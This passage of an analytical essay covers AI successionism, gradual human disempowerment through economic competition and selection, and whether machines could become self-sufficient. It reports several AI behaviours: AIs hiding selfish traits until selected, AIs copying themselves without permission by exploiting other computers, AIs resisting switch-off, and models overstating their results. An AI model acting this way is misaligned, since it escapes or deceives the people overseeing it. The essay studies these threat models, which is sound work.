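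Critics sometimes call successionism a religion, and some of its supporters describe it in religious terms. Verdon calls effective accelerationism a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. The biologist's idea of a select group passing on to the next stage while others are left behind also resembles beliefs found in many religions. But unlike most religions, which promise believers something, Sutton's version of successionism doesn't promise them even survival.

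Whether a view is a religion matters less than whether anything would change its supporters' minds. Sutton at least sets a condition, "if it was really true," that could turn out to be false, though it is hard to see how anyone could test it. A believer who would welcome machines whatever they were like would be acting on faith. Samuel doesn't object to a spiritual answer. She thinks that what humans should become is partly a spiritual question, and that humanists have left successionists to answer it almost alone.

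### Kulveit's account of why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks the reasons people give for successionism are not the main explanation for why they believe in it. He sets aside whether it is true and treats it as a set of memes, ideas that people pass on with small changes. People are especially likely to keep and repeat an idea that relieves mental discomfort, and he argues that AI now produces a great deal of such discomfort.

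Someone who builds AI may believe both that it could kill everyone and that they are a good person. They may grieve that machines will outdo them at the work they are proudest of. Extinction is dreadful to think about, so any story that makes it seem less bad is more attractive. People also like to be on the right side of history. After a few centuries in which technology mostly made life better, it is hard to believe the next invention will be different.

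Successionism eases all of these at once. It lets AI builders see themselves as heroes, obsolete workers see themselves as proud parents, and both see human extinction as leaving an inheritance to machines. Kulveit accepts that most people relieve the pressure in easier ways, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build AI first. He calls successionism a less common result of the same pressure.

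The argument for machine successors draws on ideas that already existed. Kulveit lists contempt for human beings, the extension of moral concern from other races and species to machines, the belief that history has a direction, and admiration for strength. Samuel Butler had used versions of several of these by 1863, before anyone worried about having built a dangerous computer. Kulveit is explaining why the ideas spread now rather than where they came from, so this doesn't refute him. But it does mean that some people reach the view without the pressures he describes.

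Kulveit adds that AIs can now spread the ideas too. Some users give attention and protection to chatbot personas that seem conscious or talk of a grand partnership between humans and AI, and this keeps those personas going. Companies counteract this by training their assistants to seem harmless. He expects AIs mostly to spread soft versions of the ideas, about partnership and AI rights, rather than calls for replacement. In a later piece, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, he argues that cultural evolution running on AIs is itself a threat to humanity's existence.

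### Testing the account

Kulveit's explanation depends on AI builders feeling torn, and there is some reason to think they do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so at least half of them had chosen to work in a field that they gave a 5% or greater chance of causing such an outcome. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us".

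But people can give a frightening estimate of AI risk when asked and seldom think about it otherwise. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of the nearly 4,000 researchers it covers were preoccupied with everyday problems in how people use AI rather than with an apocalypse. Most builders may feel too little discomfort to need a new ideology to relieve it, though the discomfort could still be acute for the minority who work on the most powerful models.

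Kulveit also holds that the pressure grows as very capable AI gets closer, and is strongest among people socially close to those building it. Researchers could test both claims by asking the same questions every year of people in AI laboratories, in other technology companies and in unrelated jobs. The results would count against him if agreement with successionism stayed flat while AI improved, or if it was as common in unrelated jobs as in AI laboratories. Nobody seems to have run such a survey.

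A good test of Kulveit's explanation would measure people's discomfort first and see who later took up the idea of machine successors. Interviewing existing successionists would not be enough, because reported discomfort would fit his explanation, and if they reported none, he could reply that the belief had cured it. Researchers could also remind half of a group of AI workers of the dangers of their work, give the other half something neutral to read, and then ask everyone how they felt about machine successors. If the reminded half were no more favorable than the other half, that would count against his explanation.

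### Whether the explanation counts against the belief

Even a perfect explanation of why people hold a belief would not show that the belief is false. Suppose a man finds a lump on his neck and badly wants it to be harmless. His friends are right to ignore his confidence that it is, because he would feel confident either way. But they can't learn anything about the lump from his wish, and if a scan shows a harmless cyst, the scan is as reliable as it would be for someone who didn't have that wish.

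Kulveit's account works in the same way. If he is right, the fact that some clever people in AI laboratories favour succession is weak evidence that succession would be good, since relief would have attracted them to the idea whether or not it was true. His account doesn't affect Shiller's argument, which has to be judged on its premises. Kulveit does think successionism is "both false and dangerous", but the reasons he gives in an appendix are separate from his account of how it spreads.

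The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He has a point, since believing oneself among the few who can see a catastrophe coming may be flattering as well as frightening. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of "doom" and had made notes for an essay on it.

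Successionists explain their opponents in almost the same terms. According to Lanier, some of them think people can't be trusted on the subject because a "mind virus" makes them favour humans over AI. Neither side's explanation of the other's thinking helps anyone decide whether machines should replace people.

### What the public thinks of human extinction

No pollster seems to have asked a representative sample whether they would want AI to succeed humanity. The closest evidence comes from questions about extinction in general. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good, bad or neither if humans died out within about a century. Between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said it would be good.

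The last group is small but larger than one might expect, and not obviously smaller than the groups in Critch's estimates for AI professionals. But the surveys were small. In the largest, 17 of 251 Americans called extinction good, so the true share among people like them could plausibly be from 4% to 11%. A few people will also give a strange answer to almost any question. The question did not mention machines, and those who meant their answer may have thought that extinction would be good for other animals, or just that people deserve it.

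Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, whereas Shiller proposes that humanity fade away comfortably. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average considered both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for this view were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Good successors might preserve much of the progress, and a gentle ending would remove the pain. Shiller would still have to persuade people that artificial children could satisfy the duty to future generations.

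Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, looked more closely at what people think would be lost in extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the step from none to 80% adds 6.4 billion deaths, and the step from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only the dead will think the first step is worse. Parfit thought the second was worse because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years, and extinction would make that impossible.

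The researchers gave different groups different versions of the story. Most people ranked the three outcomes in the obvious order, and the researchers asked those people which of the two steps between outcomes was worse.

| Version of the catastrophe | British people who thought the last step was worse | Americans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| It kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
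| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to forget the long term unless reminded of it. The version closest to a gentle extinction is the one in which people can't have children but nobody is killed. More British participants noticed in this version that the last step would end the human future, although the difference among Americans was not quite statistically significant. So making extinction painless may not make it acceptable, and could instead draw attention to what else people would lose.

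In the utopia version, extinction meant no more human lives and the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture. But machine successors could keep the knowledge and much of the culture, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss people attribute to the disappearance of humans themselves. An extra version, in which everyone dies but conscious machines carry on with science and music, would show this.

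That version would be especially interesting to try on people who work to prevent extinction. Schubert and colleagues recruited some through effective altruist channels, and 24 of the 28 who ranked the basic outcomes in the usual order thought the last step was worse. This fits poorly with the idea that such people don't mind human extinction. But if they mind because a vast future would be lost, a machine civilisation with a vast future of its own might reassure them more than it would reassure someone mourning the dead.

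The general public seems lukewarm about the idea that a new happy person makes the world better, a belief that often leads to successionism. Americans' average agreement was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. Those who agreed more were more likely to think human extinction was bad. The belief can thus make someone more opposed to an empty future but, if machines can be happy, more open to a future with machines and no people.

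### Fear of AI and willingness to be ruled by it

Polls about AI and extinction mostly measure what people expect or fear. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic or climate change. 63% of those who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. AI users tended to be younger, and younger people worried more about extinction generally, which may explain part of the gap. The poll is old, but it is a reason not to assume that people who like using AI would be happy for it to replace them.

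A more recent poll suggests something closer to indifference. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. More than nine in ten of that group (25% of all respondents) did not name AI as one of their two most important issues.

People seem to care about extinction when someone brings it up, but to care more about everyday concerns such as healthcare the rest of the time. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. In another, people who ranked eight issues put it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People may fail to resist a replacement they would hate, so a lack of resistance wouldn't mean they wanted it.

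Many more people are willing to let AI govern than are willing to let humanity die out. Beliefnet reports a survey in which 41% of young American voters would give an advanced AI the authority to control most public policy. About 35% would put it in charge of the world's largest militaries, although the question described the purpose as reducing deaths in war, which must have raised support. These voters want AI to look after people, so they are not successionists. But if AI were given this authority and proved unreliable, people might be unable to take back control.

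## How competition could replace people without anyone choosing it

People could lose control of work, culture and government without any decision like a vote to put an AI in charge of public policy. This could happen if firms, audiences and officials each turned to AI for sensible reasons and the effects added up. Such gradual disempowerment requires neither people who want a machine successor nor an AI that wants power.

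### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mainly claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do because none of them has ever been able to run without people. People also steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. If AI removes the need for people, these institutions may stop serving them, even if nobody intends that.

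In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive about 60% of national output as pay, a share that has changed little in a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer earned the money for it by working. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would make things for whoever still had money.

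Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to tasks the machines couldn't do. AI may be able to do the new tasks too, and each firm has reasons to use it. Copying an AI is cheaper than training an expert, and a firm whose managers check every AI decision will be slower than a rival whose managers don't. Young people also have less reason to train for a job they expect a machine to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machine more necessary.

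Kulveit and colleagues describe two results, one milder than the other. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but their share of the economy shrinks, so they have less and less say in what it produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

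The paper treats culture as a population of ideas, stories and habits that compete to spread. Harmful ones can spread too, but until now every idea has needed human hosts, so one that ruined whoever adopted it tended to die out with them. Machines that write, recommend and repeat material could keep such an idea circulating. In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into a moody and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make a model from a different company behave like Sydney.

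Cultural disempowerment doesn't have to feel like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states around them.

Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without force. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped push states towards public schooling and wider political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work, and tend to listen to them less. An economy run by AI could have the same effect on a larger scale. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Reliable machines for surveillance and policing would remove that risk. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how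 to write them and what the existing ones meant.

A healthy institution would probably find it difficult to rescue a failing one, though it might succeed. Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, for example, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of protecting people to the state. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state for their income and have lost their economic hold over it. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

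The paper quotes Andrew Critch's estimate of about a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result. No data exist for calculating such a figure, so it mainly shows how worried he is.

### Hendrycks's argument from evolution

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Natural selection doesn't require genes or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions sufficient for it, and Hendrycks argues that AI meets them all.

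1. Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will want AIs with different goals, skills and restrictions.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, reuse their training data and imitate successful rivals.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more copies of an AI that works well, or that seems to.

Web browsers evolved in roughly this way. Internet Explorer died out even though Microsoft had bundled it with Windows, and rivals copied Chrome.

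Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After the AI goes a year without mistakes, the managers stop checking its work and just ask for a new campaign. Later they give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that do.

Hendrycks also expects competition to favour AIs with weaker scruples. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and will sometimes make more money. An AI that a business can't easily switch off will stay in use longer than one it can. He calls such traits selfish the way biologists call a cuckoo selfish, without implying conscious intention.

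This argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AIs will take over people's roles because they perform them better, and the second is that the AIs that spread will disregard people's interests. People could lose most of their influence even if only the first is true, because a perfectly obedient AI is an even better substitute for an employee than a devious AI.

### Two firms that both automate

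A firm may automate even when it can see that everyone, including itself, will be worse off. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this based on the fact that workers are also customers.

Suppose two firms share a market and each makes a profit of $20 million a year. A firm would save $8 million by replacing its workers with AI. But the workers it laid off would spend $10 million less in the market, and each firm would bear half of that loss.

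| | Firm B keeps its workers | Firm B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its workers | A makes $20m, B makes $20m | A makes $15m, B makes $23m |
| Firm A automates | A makes $23m, B makes $15m | A makes $18m, B makes $18m |

If B keeps its workers, A makes $23 million by automating and $20 million by keeping its own. If B automates, A makes $18 million by automating and $15 million by keeping its workers. Either way, A makes $3 million more by automating, and the same is true of B. So both automate and make $18 million each instead of the $20 million they started with, and their former workers are worse off too.

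In general, let s be what a firm saves by automating, ℓ the spending that its layoffs remove from the market, and N the number of firms. Each firm gains from automating when

s > ℓ/N,

but all of them lose by doing it together when s < ℓ. A monopolist would bear the whole loss itself and would keep its workers. With ten firms, each would automate even if it saved only a little over $1 million, because its rivals would bear nine tenths of the damage.

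In a simple version of the argument, competing to automate lowers owners' combined profits only when AI is fairly expensive. A firm saves the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI, while the laid-off worker cuts spending by at most the full wage. As AI becomes nearly free, the saving approaches the full wage and catches up with the lost spending, so owners profit from automating everything and only the workers lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms still automate more than is best for their combined profits if each further task is harder to automate than the last. In one of their examples, AI costs 30% of a wage, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income and spend half their income in the market. Each automated task then saves 70% of a wage and removes sales worth 35% of a wage. With many competing firms, they automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their combined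 profits.

The loss in a delegation game can be something other than sales. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes one in which two companies run the dominant AI platforms. Each can phase in automation with guaranteed jobs for people, or automate as fast as possible. If only one holds back, it loses its clients. If neither does, both face mass unemployment, unrest and perhaps an emergency ban. For Kulveit and colleagues, the shared loss would be human influence, which companies don't record in their accounts.

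### From 1% of the market to half

Competition can also replace people if no human-run firm ever changes its mind. It is enough that AI-run firms grow faster. Let g_A be the yearly growth of AI-run firms and g_H that of human-run firms. The odds, meaning the AI-run share divided by the human-run share, are multiplied each year by

(1 + g_A)/(1 + g_H).

If AI-run firms start with 1% of the market, the odds are 1 to 99. They hold half of it when the odds reach 1, which takes

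t = ln(99) / ln((1 + g_A)/(1 + g_H)) years.

| Growth of AI-run firms | Growth of human-run firms | Years from 1% to half | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | About 70 | About 140 |
| 40% | 3% | About 15 | About 30 |

In the faster case, human-run firms would be 56% larger after 15 years than at the start, so the people working in them might not notice their relative disempowerment. But after 30 years, the whole market would be about 240 times its original size. Energy or materials would probably run short long before then, and people might have to compete with machines for them.

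The formula assumes that growth rates are constant and that every firm is run either by humans or by AI, but real firms will mix the two. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AIs before they compete against AIs alone. If the AI's suggestions pull a team's work away from what its human members value, but the team still outperforms people working without AI, important work could drift away from human values while people still approve it.

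### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 designs or give 20 haircuts, while a person can produce one design or give two haircuts. If they trade one haircut for two designs, the person can spend the hour giving two haircuts and receive four designs, instead of making one. The machine's owner gives up four designs, but the machine saves the six minutes it would have spent on those haircuts, which is enough time to make ten. Both the person and the owner are better off, although the machine is better at both jobs.

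The principle guarantees that trade will leave people better off than working alone with the same resources, but not that they will earn a living wage. If anyone can add another machine for $10 an hour, and machine haircuts cost 50 cents each, a person who gives two haircuts an hour can't charge more than $1 an hour unless customers will pay extra for a human barber. Designs would be very cheap, but food and housing need land and energy, which machines can also use. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that such competition could push the price of necessities beyond what people can pay.

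Some customers want a person, which may protect some jobs for a long time. People pay to hear live music that they could hear at home for free. But people who sell services are usually strangers to their customers, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, most people preferred discussing an emotional experience with an AI to discussing it with a stranger. Customers also need money. If people received 5% of all income and spent half of it on one another's services, paid human work would make up 2.5% of the economy. That could still provide a comfortable living in a very rich economy, but it would give workers little bargaining power.

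### Owning the machines and outvoting them

People could live on dividends instead of wages, which is what Amadori and colleagues mean when they describe people remaining in the economy as owners of capital. But many people now own almost nothing, so they would depend on redistribution from the start.

Owners can lose their position as well. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs during it. If the law let AIs own property, the formula for market share would also apply to wealth. Suppose investments return 10% a year, and people spend four percentage points of that on living expenses while AI-run funds reinvest everything. The AI share of wealth would grow from 1% to half in about 124 years. A law against AI ownership would prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues propose such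 a restriction.

Ownership also differs from control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A shareholder can receive dividends from a company whose decisions nobody understands, but can't set goals for the company and ensure it achieves them. By this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it.

Votes might protect people who have neither jobs nor shares. Pensioners don't work and cost governments a lot of money, yet they are among the groups that politicians least like to offend. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These examples suggest that Kulveit and colleagues may overstate the importance of economic dependence. But Norway, like every state with pensioners, still needs people to staff its army, courts and police. No one has yet seen whether elections would still constrain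 a government that didn't need its people for any of this work.

### Whether AI is bred or evolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders chose which dogs had puppies, and in most breeds they chose the friendly and obedient ones. Selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind, but when someone with foresight controls reproduction, the result depends on what that person wants. Developers currently decide which AI models to copy, change or withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich think AI is domesticated.

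The market-share formula can show how much this matters. If businesses make 1.2 copies of each rule-bending AI for every copy of a law-abiding one, the ratio of rule-benders to law-abiding AIs grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, and the rule-benders' share rises from 1% to half in about 25 generations. If inspectors remove a quarter of the rule-benders each generation, the factor becomes 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the rule-benders gradually disappear, even though Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

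Competition can also make products safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, under strict rules, and flying has become much less dangerous. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected price competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand well how models work inside. They reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA either. But a breeder's mistake produced only a bad-tempered dog or a poisonous potato, which couldn't work out what the breeder was testing for, whereas an AI might.

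An AI might hide its selfishness until after it has been selected. Boudry and Friederich call this nearly circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves, since the AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to want to hide it. They are right about the explanation, but the danger remains if the selfishness comes from somewhere else, such as training on human writing. *Instrumental succession* compares this training to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, because habits that people have learned, presumably including some bad ones, pass directly into the model.

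Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because developers have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. If an AI fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. They add that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without anyone's permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

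Copying of that kind matters because both sides agree about what would happen if AI escaped human control and reproduced by itself. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that Darwinian selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things. He disputes how close AI is to reproducing outside human control. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) sensibly suggest that regulators decide in advance what to measure, and check whether the whole system around a model can copy, vary and select its successors.

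Boudry and Friederich make a strong case against the claim that market competition alone will produce selfish AI. Their argument is much less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because AI could take over human work without being selfish, just as domesticated sheepdogs took over a job that people would otherwise do on foot.

### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster while hardly anyone organises, strikes or votes against it. He expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they think is coming, just as depositors withdraw their money when they hear a rumour that their bank is about to fail.

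This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends present trends. But expectations can speed up automation as well as slow it down, since a firm that believes its rivals are about to automate has a reason to go first. People's power to resist also depends on timing, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think people won't necessarily notice what is happening and unite to stop it, partly because some of the harms may be hard to recognise in advance.

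Resistance also affects whether disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the loss is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence, so showing that machines do more and people decide less is not enough. For example, a country that had automated its tax office could return to the old system if it had kept people who could run it. If it had let those skills die out, it might still have the legal right to take over again but be unable to do so.

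### What had changed by late 2026

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, over 60% do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. If AI gave its users a large advantage across the whole economy, more companies should have seen an effect on profit, although competition can make them pass savings on to customers.

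Some firms have already cut jobs on a large scale. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and that its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in more than half of the cases. Executives may find it more flattering to credit AI than to admit that they hired too many people. Even if all 100,000 had been Americans who lost their jobs to AI, they would be less than 0.1% of the American workforce.

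Past automation usually created new tasks to replace those it removed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that it has done so less reliably over the past four decades, and that AI is hitting entry-level workers hardest so far. They also quote an estimate that about 80% of American workers have jobs with tasks that language models could affect. That estimate is weak evidence of how many will lose their jobs, because it also counts workers such as a nurse whose paperwork gets quicker.

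Automating AI research matters especially because it could speed up everything else. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't show how much people contributed, since a change an engineer requested in one sentence could count the same as one that took a week. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

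The independent evaluator METR saw a clearer change at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

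People were still better at choosing what to try. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. The models' reports also overstated their results, which is a reason for people to keep checking their work.

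These figures all measure use, output or speed. To track disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues would also want to know what share of major company decisions AI mostly makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Both could be high at a firm that employs as many people as ever.

### Whether rules could slow the process

In the two-firm game, agreeing not to automate doesn't help, because each firm still gains $3 million by breaking the agreement. A basic income doesn't help either, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, of the policies they examine, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example, a $5 million tax would charge each firm that automates for the damage it does to the other. Automating would then cost a firm $2 million instead of earning it $3 million, so both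 would keep their workers.

A real government would have trouble working out the right tax, and the model leaves out what customers gain from cheaper or better products. A tax in one country might also send business to firms in another. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same difficulty about limits on AI in general, which they expect to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to comply may become the most powerful.

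People who build AI have asked for rules that would bind all of them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

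In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) argues that the law should require companies at the frontier to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators into their laboratories. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block dangerous training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

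Amodei can consistently ask for a rule while his company keeps racing, just as a firm in the game would vote for a tax it would never impose on itself alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was less charitable and called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Mandatory assessments could burden small companies more than large ones, but the waiting period is harder to explain that way because it would mainly hold back the companies with the strongest models.

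Companies that try to arrange a slowdown among themselves face a legal risk as well as the temptation to cheat. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). A law would avoid that problem, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort in their letter.

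Waiting periods would add a modest delay. If a company would otherwise build a much stronger model every year, a 90-day wait before each would stretch four generations from four years to about five. Evaluators could use the extra year to find dangerous models, and governments could write better laws. But Amodei's proposals apply to the companies that build the most advanced AI, while most of the handovers that Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen elsewhere. For example, an insurer could replace its claims department during the 90 days, using a model already on sale.

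## Whether machines could survive without people

An insurer that hands its claims department to AI still depends on people, because people run the power stations and chip factories that keep the AI working. Machines could outperform people at every office job and still need them to run these facilities. To replace humanity permanently, machines would have to be self-sufficient, meaning that a machine economy could maintain and rebuild itself without human labour.

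In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggested a test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The test is whether the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

### What the machines would have to do

To stay switched on, the AIs would have to run the power stations and repair the grid, the cooling systems and the buildings that house their chips. Chips wear out, so the AIs would eventually have to make new ones by mining very pure quartz, refining it into silicon wafers, and etching circuits into them with lithography machines. They would need robots to do nearly all of this work and to repair other robots.

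Machines would also have to correct their own errors. When a model learns a bad behavior in training today, people can notice it and retrain the model. Without people, a blind spot shared by every copy might go unnoticed. Cotra adds some rarer problems, such as pollution from the machines' own industry and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

AIs that killed everyone before they could survive without people would also destroy themselves. But Cotra thinks AIs might take control of the world much earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work.

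### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers worked on a smaller version of this problem in 1980, at a ten-week NASA summer study in California. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recounts that the study's leaders meant to avoid self-copying machines as too controversial, until NASA's head, Robert Frosch, came and insisted on them. An earlier NASA group had estimated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while machinery that could copy itself would take less than 20.

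Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a lunar factory that would start from a 100-ton "seed". Some robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs with focused sunlight, and others would dig up more soil to feed a chemical plant, a parts workshop and an assembly area.

The main difficulty was closure, the share of its own materials and parts that such a system can make. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain that a machine added to fill one gap can open others, because it has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds. The full list is then

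1,000 + 1,000r + 1,000r² + … = 1,000/(1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the factory needs 2,000 kinds of part, and if r is 0.9, it needs 10,000. If r is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Human industry as a whole proves that full closure is possible, since existing machines and their operators make every kind of machine. But nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Full closure also required processing much more lunar soil. In all three versions the team considered, the factory could supply at least 90% of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery. Supplying everything took 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used as wide a range as American industry. The team thought it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and ship the rest from Earth as "vitamins". These would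 probably be items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

A 100-ton factory with 95% closure, meaning it can make 95% of its own parts by weight, needs 5 tons of "vitamins", or imported parts, for every copy. Ten rounds of doubling would produce 1,023 copies and use 5,115 tons of vitamins, so the factories would need more from Earth as they multiplied, and the copying would stop if the shipments did. Measuring closure by weight also makes a system look more independent than it is, because a robot without its processor may be 99% complete by weight and still be unable to move.

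Closure applies to energy and information as well as matter. *Are self replicating machines feasible* identifies the need for nearly 100% closure in all three as the most critical issue. A lunar factory that made all its own parts but took instructions from engineers in Houston would fail Cotra's test.

NASA never funded the project. On Earth, the Japanese company FANUC was planning a plant in which robots would make robots. Freitas and Zachary report that it expected to start with 100 staff and $70 million of output a year, and to reach 200 staff and $300 million within five years. Output per person would roughly double, but the plant would still employ more people.

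### How fast a robot economy could grow

Suppose that a robot economy takes T years to produce machinery worth as much as all the machinery it has, and that its parts last L years. Its growth rate is

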